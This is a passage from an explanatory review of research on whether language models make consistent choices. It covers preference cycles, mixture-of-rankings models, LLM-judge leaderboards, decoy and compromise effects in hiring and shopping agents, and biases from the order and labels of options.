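Their closer study of one small model, Qwen3 4B, suggests why. With reasoning on, it calculated the average payoff of a gamble and took the gamble almost exactly when that average exceeded the sure payment. Offered $5 for certain or a 10% chance of $100, such a model compares $5 with $10 and gambles. A model that reduces every option to one number and picks the larger cannot produce a cycle. But no formula converts ten minutes of happiness and the life of an alligator into the same unit, so the improvement on gambles may not extend to choices like those in the ladder experiment. For GPT-5.4,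 reasoning raised the score on life and species from 56% to 90%, but the score on religion, which comes from a single ladder, rose only from 7% to 10%.

Maximising average payoff is also only one of many consistent policies. Qwen3 almost never gambled when a prompt told it to feel fear, and always taking the sure payment can be entirely consistent. Emotional instructions changed the choices a great deal but lowered the axiom scores only modestly. *Revealed Rationality* makes the general point that coherence does not restrict which objective explains the behaviour.

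### A test for one noisy ranking

The ladder experiment kept random variation low. Chawla and colleagues instead sampled repeatedly at each model's default temperature and asked whether random variation around one ranking could explain the inconsistencies.

Their test relies on strong stochastic transitivity. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time, A should beat C at least 80% of the time. If A beats C only 65% of the time, the shortfall is 15 percentage points. When choices come from a single ranking with independent, identically distributed noise, the true win rates never fall short, because an option with higher utility than B is at least as likely as B to beat any third option. But some shortfalls will appear by chance in a finite sample, so the researchers needed to know how large those would be.

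The study covered seven open-weight models with 7 to 35 billion parameters: DeepSeek-R1 14B, GPT-OSS 20B, Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 4 31B, OLMo 3 7B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Qwen 3.6 35B. Besides comparing jokes and moral dilemmas, the models judged which of two US cities has more people and which of two radioactive isotopes has the longer half-life. Each task had 50 items, which form 1,225 pairs. Every pair appeared in both orders and under four wordings, some of which gave the model a role, such as professional comedian. Random letters labelled the options.

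To simulate a single noisy ranking, the researchers ordered the items by average win rate and fitted a curve that turns the gap between two items' averages into a win probability. The curve can have any shape as long as a larger gap never lowers the probability. They used the curve to generate 1,000 artificial sets of answers and compared the shortfalls in those sets with the real ones. In nearly every combination of model and task, the real shortfalls were larger than chance alone would explain.

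Mixing different wordings or orders could have caused this, so the researchers repeated the test within each of the eight combinations of wording and order. The excess remained statistically significant in all of them, but its size varied widely. For OLMo 3 7B on moral dilemmas, the average shortfall exceeded the simulated one by 9.2 percentage points. The excess was 1.2 points for GPT-OSS 20B on jokes and a negligible 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations.

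In one example from the moral dilemmas, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

The test assumes that all items are equally noisy, so it does not rule out a single ranking in which some items are noisier than others. The Thurstonian model of Mazeika and colleagues does not make that assumption, but even it could not reproduce the choices among the athlete, the executive and the old woman, because those choices form a cycle. The simulation also uses an item's average win rate to approximate its utility, which works best when the utilities are not too widely spread.

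### Several rankings in one model

A cycle can appear even if every single answer comes from a consistent ranking. Suppose a model uses one of three rankings, each a third of the time:

| Ranking, best first | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A | B | A |
| B, C, A | B | B | C |
| C, A, B | A | C | C |

Pooling the rankings A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B produces a cycle, although none of them contains one. A beats B in two of the three rankings, B beats C in two, and C beats A in two, so each win rate is 67%. In the eighteenth century, Condorcet described the same problem in elections.

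Chawla and colleagues built this idea into a mixture Bradley–Terry model. For each answer, the language model draws ranking k with probability π_k. It then either picks at random, with probability α_k, or follows the Bradley–Terry formula with that ranking's own utilities u_k. Adding up over all the rankings gives

P(A over B) = Σ π_k × [ α_k/2 + (1 − α_k) / (1 + e^(−[u_k(A) − u_k(B)])) ]

The random part covers cases in which a model declines to judge and says that it is picking arbitrarily.

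To count the rankings, the researchers used the effective number, e^(−Σ π_k ln π_k), which gives little weight to rankings that the model rarely uses. Two rankings with equal weight count as 2. Two with weights of 90% and 10% count as only 1.4. These are their estimates, with an asterisk where the fitting procedure did not converge well:

| Model | Moral dilemmas | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
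|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |

One ranking is enough, or very nearly enough, in nine of the 28 cases. The highest numbers of rankings are the least certain, because the researchers allowed at most five, and on artificial data their method recovered up to four reliably but did worse with five.

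In the moral dilemmas, some of the rankings are easy to interpret. Human answers from an earlier survey had an effective number of 2.57. The main human ranking, with a weight of 59%, gives priority to children and pregnant women, while another, with 26%, gives priority to doctors, executives and people who obey the law. Gemma 4 31B's single ranking resembles the main human ranking, with a correlation of 0.68. Gemma 3 12B's two rankings match neither of these human rankings.

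The factual tasks show that a model can produce several rankings without having several sets of values. Denver is the 19th largest US city, but DeepSeek-R1 14B places it third, nearly level with New York, in two rankings with a combined weight of 41%, and 41st out of 50 in its main ranking. A city's size is a matter of fact, so competing values don't explain the difference. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion. The same could be true of some rankings of jokes or moral choices, but it would be harder to detect there because there is no correct answer to compare them with.

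They also tested whether the extra rankings help to predict choices, using pairs they had left out of the fit. The mixture predicted win rates at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry ranking in most cases. The gains were largest for half-lives and moral dilemmas, and small or absent for jokes and city populations. This is reasonable evidence that the mixture captures something real in the first two tasks. The evidence is weak for jokes, because the fit gave five of the seven models more than one ranking and these barely improved the predictions.

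OLMo 3 7B's answers about half-lives are a problem for the theory. The mixture fits them with one ranking, but when wording and order are fixed, their shortfall exceeds the simulated one by 7.7 points, one of the largest excesses in the study. A single Bradley–Terry ranking cannot produce such an excess. Gemma 3 12B shows the same mismatch on half-lives, with an excess of 4.1 points. Neither noise nor a mixture explains the inconsistency in these two cases.

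A mixture of consistent rankings can produce only some cycles. Each ranking can agree with at most two of the three choices in a cycle, so the three win rates can never add up to more than 200%. The example with A, B and C is exactly at this limit. If each option beat the next 80% of the time, the total would be 240%, and no mixture of consistent rankings could explain it.

This limit also applies to the ladder experiment. If a model always picks step 4 over step 3, every ranking in the mixture must have step 4 higher. Any ranking that puts step 3 above the alligator then puts step 4 above it too, so the win rate against the alligator cannot dip from step 3 to step 4. With nearly perfect agreement within ladders, a mixture allows only very small dips. Larger dips, if they are not noise, are evidence against both a mixture and a single ranking.

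The limit need not hold for a mixture if the question itself affects which ranking the model uses. A question about an alligator might lead the model to rank by animal welfare, while a question about two degrees of happiness would not. Ajayi and colleagues similarly suggest that each comparison may trigger a different response to its framing. But if the weights can change with every question, a mixture can fit any pattern of choices, so the theory needs evidence other than the choices themselves.

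Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, used the limit as a formal test. They gave ten versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 choices between simple gambles, in six formats, and collected 60,000 answers. Some of the gambles come from a 1969 experiment by Tversky and can produce a cycle without any noise or any change of ranking:

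| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize |
|---|---|---|
| A | 7/24 | $5.00 |
| B | 8/24 | $4.75 |
| C | 9/24 | $4.50 |
| D | 10/24 | $4.25 |
| E | 11/24 | $4.00 |

A person who ignores a difference of 1/24 in the chance of winning and takes the larger prize prefers A to B, B to C, C to D and D to E. But the chances for A and E differ by 4/24, which is too much to ignore, so the person takes E over A. The choices form a cycle because the rule considers two attributes separately.

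The Llama models rarely violated either rule. Of 600 statistical tests, only 11 gave substantial evidence of a violation, ten against the mixture and one against weak stochastic transitivity, all in versions with chat or instruction training. In most cases the mixture described the answers best. This is modest support for it, because a model that chooses each option in every pair about half the time satisfies both rules without having much of a preference. The models are also several years old.

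The mixture of rankings therefore describes the choices compactly, but its better statistical fit does not show that the models make them that way. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot separate a mixture from noise that the items share, and they note that comparing options on several attributes is also known to produce cycles. They propose looking for evidence of the rankings in the models' written reasoning or internal activity.

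### Cycles in model judges

Cycles matter in practice when a language model judges other models' answers. AlpacaEval, a widely used benchmark, compares each tested model with a fixed baseline model and ranks them by how often the judge prefers their answers. This works only if the ranking would be the same with another baseline.

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested that assumption with 20 models and two judges, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo. They used the judge's probabilities for its two possible verdicts rather than counting sampled letters, so random sampling had little influence, and they averaged over both orders of the models' answers. They then counted the instructions on which the judge's preferences among three models' answers formed a cycle.

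GPT-4-Turbo's judgments formed a cycle on 4.0% of instructions when the three models differed clearly in quality and on 8.5% when they were similar. For GPT-3.5-Turbo the rate was between 21% and 23% in every case, little better than the 25% expected from random choices. Xu and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5-Turbo could not tell the answers apart and relied on biases such as a preference for one position. They found that position bias contributes to the cycles but is not the only cause.

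A count of cycles doesn't measure how large each inconsistency is. If a judge is certain that A beats B and that B beats C, a 49% preference for A over C counts as a cycle just as 0% would. The researchers therefore also measured the difference between each observed win rate and the rate that the Bradley–Terry formula predicts from the other two pairs. GPT-4-Turbo's results were again worst with similar models, and GPT-3.5-Turbo did worse than GPT-4-Turbo throughout.

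Averaging GPT-4-Turbo's judgments over all the instructions removed the cycles, but the ranking still depended on the baseline. For example, the order of Llama 3 70B and Claude 3 Opus changed with the baseline. This can happen without a cycle. Suppose model A beats one baseline 60% of the time and model B beats it 55% of the time, while against another baseline A wins 50% and B wins 58%. A then ranks higher on the first leaderboard and B on the second, whichever of them wins a direct comparison. If the win rates followed the Bradley–Terry model, every baseline would give the same order.

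Xu and colleagues recommend a round-robin tournament, in which every model meets every other, followed by a Bradley–Terry fit. This raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard built from human votes, from 95.0% to 96.4%. The improvement is small, and both judges are now old, so their cycle rates are weak evidence about current ones. But rankings could depend on the baseline with any judge whose win rates depart from the Bradley–Terry pattern. The main drawback of a full tournament is the number of comparisons, since a new model in a field of 20 has to meet 19 others instead of one baseline. Xu and colleagues also describe a scheme that matches the new model with opponents of similar strength, which needs about five comparisons and gives nearly the same ranking.

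## How adding a third option changes the choice

Testing independence and regularity requires changing the set of options. Psychologists and marketing researchers have run such tests on people for decades, usually by adding one option to a pair. Most experiments on language models reuse these designs.

### Attraction, compromise and similarity

Suppose a shopper chooses between headphones A and B and picks each half the time. The shop then adds C, D or E:

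| Headphones | Price | Quality out of 100 | Relation to A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $60 | 50 | |
| B | $120 | 70 | |
| C | $135 | 65 | Costs more than B and is worse |
| D | $180 | 90 | Makes B the middle option |
| E | $125 | 72 | Almost the same as B |

One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one. B dominates C, but A does not, because C has higher quality than A. In 1982, Huber, Payne and Puto reported that adding an option like C raises the share of the option that dominates it. This is the attraction effect, and C is the decoy. If C raised A's share instead, *Associative Networks in Decision Making* (2026) would call that a repulsion effect.

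In the compromise effect, which Simonson described in 1989, adding D puts B between A and D on both price and quality, and people become more willing to choose B. *Associative Networks in Decision Making* defines the effect as a rise in B's share, while *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) defines it as B becoming the most common choice. If A and B each had a 50% share before D was added, and the shares then became 30% for A, 40% for B and 30% for D, only the second definition would count this as a compromise effect.

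In the similarity effect, which Tversky explained in 1972, a new option takes most of its share from the option it resembles, so adding E hurts B more than A. In Tversky's theory, elimination by aspects, the chooser picks an attribute, drops every option that falls short on it, and repeats this with other attributes until one option is left. If the shopper looks at price first half the time, A still gets those purchases. B and E split the rest, as the red bus and the blue bus did, so the shares become 50% for A and 25% each for B and E.

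Adding C should make B more likely to be chosen, while adding E should make it less likely, even though both are close to B. An experimenter who adds a slightly different version of an option may therefore get either effect, depending on whether the new version is clearly worse than the original.

A chooser can also show one effect without the others. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* examines rules that rank the options on each attribute and add up the ranks. In a simple version, an option gets one point for each rival it beats on price and one for each rival it beats on quality. A and B start with one point each. When the shop adds C, A has two points, both for price, and B has three, because it beats C on price and both rivals on quality. If the shop adds D instead, all three options have two points, so this rule produces the attraction effect but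 not the compromise effect.

### Proportional shares

For a choice set S of any size, the Bradley–Terry formula becomes

P(A from S) = e^u(A) / Σ e^u(j), summed over every option j in S

In the multinomial logit model, the share of choices that go to option A is e^u(A) divided by the sum of e^u over all the options, where u is an option's utility. Adding option C to a choice between A and B makes the sum larger but leaves e^u(A) and e^u(B) unchanged, so the shares of A and B shrink by the same proportion. If C takes 2% of choices, A and B each keep 98% of their previous shares. An even split between A and B should therefore become 49% for A, 49% for B and 2% for C.

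Suppose A and B each have a 50% share, and adding C changes the shares to 38% for A, 60% for B and 2% for C. The ratio of A to B falls from 1 to 0.63, which breaks independence. B's share rises, which breaks regularity and so rules out fixed utilities with fixed noise. Researchers often report such changes in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio between two shares. Here the log-odds of B over A rise from 0 to 0.46.

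An added option that hardly anyone chooses can violate independence only slightly without also violating regularity. With C at 2%, regularity keeps both A and B at or below 50%, so neither can fall below 48%. E takes a quarter of the choices and doubles the ratio of A to B, yet regularity still holds. A decoy is therefore a more serious test of fixed utilities than a near-copy.

### Decoys in hiring decisions

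Valkanova and Yordanov (2024), in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo for the attraction effect. They told the models to act as a fair recruiter and named two equally important qualifications for the job. For a nursing job, the target candidate had three years of experience in clinical decision-making and six in patient care, while the competitor had six and three. The decoy had two and five, so it was worse than the target on both but better than the competitor in patient care.

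The researchers used six jobs and put the candidates in every possible order. They read the probabilities of GPT-3.5's answers directly and drew 100 answers per order from GPT-4, or 600 in total.

Adding the decoy raised the target's share for all six jobs with GPT-3.5 and for five with GPT-4. The exception was the mechanical engineer job, where the effect appeared once the decoy had the same degree as the target. The average effect was larger for GPT-4, the more capable model. Both models also had strong position biases, but these move the three candidates' averaged shares towards a third each, so they could not raise a target's share above a third.

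The researchers then gave the decoy every combination of qualification levels. A decoy that was worse than only one of the other two candidates, the target or the competitor, helped that candidate. A decoy worse than both had little influence. This pattern is better evidence of attraction than the average effect, because a model merely confused by a third candidate would not produce it. GPT-4 also showed signs of a compromise effect, since the target's share rose when a third candidate with one year of one skill and eight of the other made the target the middle option.

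An irrelevant detail also affected GPT-3.5's choices. The decoy was more effective when its description used the same pronoun as the target's. Male targets gained from almost any decoy, but a male decoy lowered a female target's share in two of the six jobs. People find similar candidates easier to compare, and human recruiters have shown a related pattern. GPT-4 showed no consistent effect of gender.

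A warning that explained the attraction effect and gave an example did not reliably reduce the effect. The comparison covers only six jobs, so it could easily miss a moderate improvement. With GPT-4, the warning weakened or reversed the effect for the house cleaner and social psychologist jobs and slightly strengthened it for the others. The models had to answer with a single letter, so they could not reason about the warning before answering.

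Valkanova and Yordanov point out that applicants could exploit the effect by submitting a second, slightly worse CV under another name. An outdated CV left in a company's database could produce the effect by accident. Liu and He (2024) found a decoy effect in judgments of credibility. Models rated misinformation as more credible when a more blatant piece of misinformation was also present, and this happened across more topics and conditions than it did with people.

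### Simulated consumers

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) did not find the attraction effect in GPT-4.1. They gave the model one person's answers to more than 500 survey questions and asked it to answer new questions as that person would. They call the result a digital twin.

In the test of context effects, 501 people and their twins made the same three purchases. One offered two options, one added a decoy, and one added an option meant to make the target a compromise. The products were printers, televisions and telephone plans, and the researchers wrote new descriptions that the model could not have seen in training. The table shows how the added option changed the log-odds of choosing the target, as coefficients from a statistical model:

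| Added option | People | Digital twins |
|---|---|---|
| Decoy | +0.18 (p = 0.01) | −0.24 (p = 0.10) |
| Option that makes the target a compromise | +0.06 (p = 0.38) | −0.54 (p < 0.001) |

People showed the attraction effect, but the twins did not. Neither group showed a compromise effect overall, although people who took longer to choose did. Peng and colleagues take the twins' results as evidence of hyper-rationality, a tendency to behave more like a textbook decision-maker than the person they imitate.

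The data don't fully support that reading. Overall, the twins chose the target far more often than people did, a difference of 2.84 in log-odds. With a gap that size, if a person chose the target half the time, the twin would choose it about 94% of the time. A decoy can't add much to a share that is already so high. The negative compromise result is also not clearly rational or irrational. An option like D is a serious rival to B, so the logit formula predicts that it will take some of B's share. A test for a compromise effect would then have to compare B's share with A's.

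Unlike the recruiter, a twin predicts what someone else would choose, so an effect could be missing because the twin predicted people's choices poorly. The twins predicted 59% of individual choices correctly on the decoy trials, compared with 33% for guessing.

Another of the study's experiments, on whether people stick with a preselected option, suggests that models may reproduce effects described in their training data. The twins showed a strong effect on a well-known question about organ donation, although the people showed none. Only the people showed the effect on a less familiar question about green energy. Peng and colleagues think the organ-donation study was in the training data. The hiring experiment follows the layout of classic decoy studies, with two attributes that trade off against each other, so exposure to those studies may explain part of its result too.

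### Shrinking the list of recommendations

Researchers can also remove options. The economist Amartya Sen proposed two conditions for choices from lists of different lengths. Condition α, or contraction, requires the best film on a list of ten to remain the best when the list is cut to five, provided it is still on the list. For a chooser with no randomness, this is equivalent to regularity. *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections* (2020) notes that some theorists also call condition α independence of irrelevant alternatives. Condition β, or expansion, requires that if two films are tied for best on a short list, either both or neither are best on a longer list that includes them.

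Upadhyay, in *Do LLM Recommenders Obey Preference Axioms?*, tested both conditions with recommendation tasks that draw on MovieLens-100K, a public set of film ratings. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and Phi-3.5-mini, all small open models from 2024 or earlier. The violation rates cover the range across the four models:

| Condition | Violation rate |
|---|---|
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | 30–59% |
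| Sen's α | 37–65% |
| Transitivity | 5–13% |
| Sen's β | 4–6% |

Upadhyay concludes that the models are much less consistent when they choose from sets than when they compare pairs. The raw rates exaggerate this difference, because a given amount of noise produces more violations of α than of transitivity. A chooser that picks at random forms a cycle in 25% of triples, but it violates α 50% of the time when a list shrinks from three films to two, and 75% when it shrinks from five to four. The low rate for β is not strong evidence of consistency, because β only applies when two films tie.

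A recommender that changes its favourite in more than a third of cases is unreliable, whatever the cause. *Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking* (2024) describes a similar problem with rankings. When the researchers removed one of four possible answers to a question, the models often changed the order of the other three. The change was largest when the removed answer was the correct one.

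### Evidence from 2026

Few decoy tests exist on general-purpose models released in 2026. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) simulates shopping by AI agents, but still relies on a study by Itzhak and colleagues that first appeared in 2023 and found stronger decoy effects after instruction tuning. The simulation adds 0.4 to a product's utility when a decoy is present, which would turn an even split into 60% to 40%. The 0.4 is a modelling assumption and was not measured on current agents.

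In the newest direct test of independence, *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) studied Jev, a more specialised commercial model that reads a text and returns a probability for each label on a list. They registered their hypotheses in advance and made 299,463 calls. Most of the texts were customer requests, such as questions to a bank, and each had a correct label.

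For each text, the researchers measured the log-odds between the correct label and the most popular wrong one, then added another label. Every kind of added label changed the log-odds by more than repeated calls with the same labels did. In the two main datasets, the typical systematic change was between 0.20 and 0.52, enough to move an even split to between 55–45 and 63–37. Repeated calls typically varied by 0.15 to 0.17.

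Adding an unrelated news topic as a third label changed the log-odds between the two original labels by 0.20 to 0.23, even though the new label received at most 0.1% of the probability. With so little probability going to the new label, the log-odds could change that much only if one of the original labels became more probable. So on individual texts, Jev appears to violate regularity (the rule that adding an option never makes an existing one more probable) as well as independence (the rule that adding an option doesn't change the ratio between existing ones).

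When a label similar to the wrong answer was added, it took most of its probability from that answer, which is a similarity effect. Rajput and colleagues conclude that their data rule out attraction, but these labels have no price or quality, so none clearly dominates another. Their result is therefore weak evidence of how Jev would treat a decoy like C.

They also added a paraphrase of the wrong answer. The logit formula and elimination by aspects make very different predictions about a copy:

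| | Correct label | Wrong label | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the addition | 65.6% | 34.4% | |
| Logit prediction | 49% | 25.5% | 25.5% |
| Elimination by aspects | 65.6% | 17.2% | 17.2% |
| Observed | 64.0% | 23.6% | 12.4% |

The correct label kept nearly all of its share, as elimination by aspects predicts. But the paraphrase got only about a third, instead of half, of the combined share for the wrong answer's two wordings. Jev treats the two wordings as partial substitutes, and neither theory fits this result.

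Longer lists made the distortion worse. When the lists were padded with unrelated labels, the typical change rose from 0.26 for four labels to 1.02 for 255, and accuracy fell from 85.3% to 81.4%. There is little comparable evidence from people, because almost all experiments on them have used three options (Devine et al., 2025). *Associative Networks in Decision Making* cites evidence that one added option has a weaker effect in larger sets. Jev's results are compatible with that, because the total change grew much more slowly than the number of labels.

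Results from two other systems suggest that the dependence comes from seeing the options together. Kev-4B scores each label separately and then scales the scores to add up to 100%. Its log-odds changed by only 0.01 to 0.03. Qwen3.5-4B-Base, a base model, saw the whole list in its prompt, and its log-odds changed by 0.70 to 1.10. Comparing the options has benefits, though. When Rajput and colleagues asked Jev a separate yes-or-no question about each label, the dependence almost disappeared, but Jev's top answer was correct 8.7 percentage points less often.

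### Human-like choices without a human-like mechanism

A model may show a human bias for a different reason than people do. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, examined this with about 140,000 product choices and 12 models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They varied the shopping situation but kept two products in every question, so they did not test the effect of adding a decoy. Their experiment is still relevant here because it measures more than the final choice.

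They tested a theory in which a person first decides what kind of purchase this is, and then weighs price and quality accordingly:

value = (weight on quality × quality) − (weight on price × price)

With a weight of 3 on quality and 1 on price, headphones A and B are both worth 90. If the shopper thinks of the purchase as a treat and raises the weight on quality to 3.5, A is worth 115 and B 125. Someone replacing a broken pair might put more weight on price and choose A.

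The theory predicts that people buying a treat will choose the premium product more often, and that their choices will respond more to small changes in quality and less to small changes in price. Sun and colleagues wrote paired cues, such as buying a treat or making an ordinary purchase, for 100 products. They then varied the price and quality of the premium product.

Every model chose the premium product more often after cues that suggest a treat than after practical cues, and the average model was more than twice as likely to do so. But the sensitivities usually did not change as the theory predicts. Across ten models, both sensitivities changed in the same direction as in humans in only 26% of the combinations of model and cue. About 25% would have matched if each sensitivity had moved up or down at random.

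Some results fit the idea that models first categorise the purchase. On a neutral question, the models chose the premium product 49% of the time after eight examples with practical cues, and 74% of the time after eight that suggested treats. Cues also had more influence when a model was undecided without one, which a fixed bonus for expensive products would not explain.

Sun and colleagues found no trend toward smaller context effects in more capable models. One might expect such a trend because limited attention is a common explanation for these effects in people. Gemma 3 27B was about three times as sensitive to the cues as Gemma 3 4B. Reasoning did not reduce the effect in any of four Qwen 3 models, and it increased the effect in two of them.

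The theory may also be wrong about people, and the researchers compared models with the theory's predictions and earlier human studies, not with people who answered the same questions. Their results are still a good reason to be cautious about the hiring experiment. GPT-4's response to decoys resembles people's, but choices alone cannot show whether it compares candidates as a recruiter does.

### When the choice set carries information

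Sun and colleagues suggest that models may infer what the user likes from the context and choose accordingly, which they call implicit personalisation. This could explain why the most advanced models in their study reacted most strongly to the cues. If so, some context effects are a sensible use of evidence about the user's tastes.

An added option can also carry information about what the user wants. A user who asks an assistant to compare A, B and the $180 headphones probably cares more about quality than one who lists only A and B. Recommending B to the first user and A to the second would look like a compromise effect, but it could be good advice for both. Similarly, if a bank's list of labels includes both "lost card" and "stolen card", "lost card" should cover fewer requests than it would alone. Jev's response to similar labels may therefore be partly reasonable, but its response to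 unrelated news topics is much harder to defend.

The hiring results are also hard to explain by information the decoy provided. The prompt said that both qualifications were equally important, so the decoy gave no information about what the employer wanted. If anything, a third applicant with two years of clinical decision-making and five of patient care suggests that patient care is the more common skill. That would be a reason to prefer the competitor, who has more clinical decision-making, but the models moved towards the target.

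Experimenters could separate the two explanations by stating in the prompt how they selected the options, or by describing the full range of products before every question, so that the third option adds no new information. If the effect persisted, it would be hard to justify as inference. Assigning the options at random is not enough, because a model may still treat a change made by chance as informative. Peng and colleagues cite earlier findings that models struggle to treat differences between prompts as arbitrary.

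How much a list of options reveals about the user also depends on who wrote it. A seller may add an expensive product to make another look moderately priced. An assistant that treats the addition as evidence of the user's taste, rather than of the seller's strategy, will recommend what the seller wants to sell.

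## Changes of order, wording and answer format

A seller who cannot add a product to a page can still move one up the list or give it a label. Moving it does not change the options, so description invariance requires the model's ranking to stay the same. A label may add information, which makes its effect harder to judge. The answer format can matter too, because a model that picks A when it has to choose may answer "it depends" if the format allows it.

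### Separating position from preference

Suppose an experimenter asks a model to choose between two hotel rooms, 100 times with room A listed first and 100 times with room B listed first:

| | Chooses A | Chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| A listed first | 90 | 10 |
| B listed first | 30 | 70 |

Room A wins 120 of the 200 choices, or 60%, so the model leans towards A. The first-listed room wins 160, or 80%, so the model also strongly favours whichever room is listed first. An experimenter who always listed A first would have seen A win 90% of the choices and mistaken much of the effect of order for a preference for A.

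Averaging the two orders stops the habit from favouring either room, but it also pulls the result towards 50%. To see by how much, suppose that preference and habit each contribute a fixed amount to the log-odds of choosing A:

log-odds of A, listed first = preference + habit

log-odds of A, listed second = preference − habit

The log-odds are 2.20 for 90% and −0.85 for 30%. Half their sum gives a preference of 0.67, and half their difference gives a habit of 1.52. Without the habit, the model would choose A 66% of the time instead of 60%. With a stronger habit, the average would be even closer to 50%. If the model always takes the first room, the average is exactly 50%, and we can't tell even from the separate rows which room it would choose without the habit.

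*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reports how often models chose by position when choosing between texts by people and texts by language models. Across 27 runs, the share of items on which the choice followed position ranged from 8% to 84%, with a median of 40%. Llama 3.1 70B chose its own product descriptions in 63% of all trials, but in 83% of the cases where it made the same choice in both orders. The second figure may be too high, because the cases where the choice stays the same in both orders are probably the easier ones.

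Repeating a question without changing it shows how much of the disagreement is noise. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) reports that Jev, the commercial labelling model, picked the same winner in 98.6% of exact repeats. Reversing the order of the statements changed the winner in 8.8% of pairs in one study and 8.5% in another, so most of those changes came from the order. Jev favoured the statement shown second in the first study, but had almost no overall preference for either position in the other. Order can therefore change many answers without producing an average preference, as long as the changes go in both directions.

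The same caution applies to averages over several models. *CCD-Bench* (2025) reports negligible position effects in questions with ten options. But its figures pool 17 models, and one model's bias toward early options could cancel another's bias toward late ones.

A model may also tend to answer with a particular letter. If the first option is always labelled A, a tendency to answer A looks the same as a tendency to choose the first option. *GYROval* (2026) cites evidence that the letter often matters more than the position. An experimenter can separate the two effects by assigning letters independently of position, as Chawla and colleagues did with their random labels.

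Reasoning can change which position a model favours. In *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026), models choose between two sentences, one of which expresses a stereotype. One model favoured the first sentence with reasoning on. With reasoning off, it favoured the second, choosing the stereotype 35.3% of the time when the stereotype came first and 93.9% when it came second. Position had almost no effect on the choices of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, which chose the stereotype 82.6% of the time when it came first and 80.7% when it came second.

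### Positions and labels in online shops

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock shop that shows eight products in two rows of four. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash received a screenshot and chose one product for a typical buyer. The researchers generated 500 pages for each of eight product types. They assigned positions and tags at random and varied prices, ratings and review counts, so differences in quality between products cannot explain the average effects.

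All three models favoured the top row. If position made no difference, eight otherwise identical products would each get 12.5% of the choices. Claude Sonnet 4 would choose a product only 4.5% of the time if it were in the bottom right corner, and about five times as often if it were in the second or third column of the top row. GPT-4.1 strongly favoured the first column, while Gemini leaned towards the third and fourth. The percentages are less certain than the direction of the effects because they come from a logit model, which assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives.

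The effect of position largely remained when Allouah and colleagues told the models to ignore position. It also persisted when the models received a plain text list instead of a screenshot, although Gemini then favoured the third product and the other two models favoured the first. A model might reasonably take a high position as a sign of quality, since shops often list the most relevant products first. However, an update to Gemini 2.5 Flash moved its preference from the bottom row to the top, which is hard to explain by any change in what position indicates about a product.

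The tags are different because they can carry real information. An "Overall Pick" tag would raise a product's share from 10% to 19.9% with GPT-4.1, 24.3% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 42.6% with Gemini. A "Sponsored" tag would lower the same 10% share to between 7.9% and 8.9%. Trusting the platform's recommendation and discounting an advertisement may both be sensible, so neither effect proves inconsistency. The experiment had no human participants, so it does not show whether people would have reacted as strongly.

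*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested both models and people. The researchers gave 17 models two product pages in separate browser tabs and told them to put the better product in the cart. In some trials they added a nudge to one page, such as a line calling the product a best seller or a top pick of the review site Wirecutter. The products in each of the 50 pairs had similar prices and ratings. In further trials, the researchers used pairs with equal ratings, then made the prices equal too. Thirty people made 50 choices each from the original pairs.

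The table shows, for some of the models, how many percentage points a product gained from being viewed first or from having a nudge:

| | Viewed first, original pairs | Viewed first, equal price and rating | Nudge, original pairs | Nudge, equal price and rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Nano | +88.8 | +92.7 | +0.5 | 0.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −35.4 | −42.7 | +0.7 | −5.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −9.2 | −23.5 | +37.2 | +55.9 |
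| GPT-4o | −10.0 | −39.5 | +30.7 | +62.1 |
| GPT-5 | +16.7 | −5.1 | +13.4 | +53.3 |
| o3 | +13.4 | −4.1 | +7.7 | +48.4 |
| People | +4.0 | not tested | +9.9 | not tested |

Order had no statistically significant effect on people's choices. With the original pairs, it significantly affected only four of the 17 models. When the ratings were equal, it affected 13, and 12 of those favoured the product they viewed second. So for most models order works partly as a tie-breaker, which does little harm if the products are equally good. GPT-4.1 Nano is an exception because it chose the first product almost regardless of the content of the pages.

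Cherep and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that the models are more susceptible than people on every dimension they measured. People saw only the original pairs, and with those pairs nudges had a larger effect on eight models than on people and a smaller effect on the other nine. The effects of 50 points or more come from pairs with equal prices and ratings, where people might also have relied more on a nudge.

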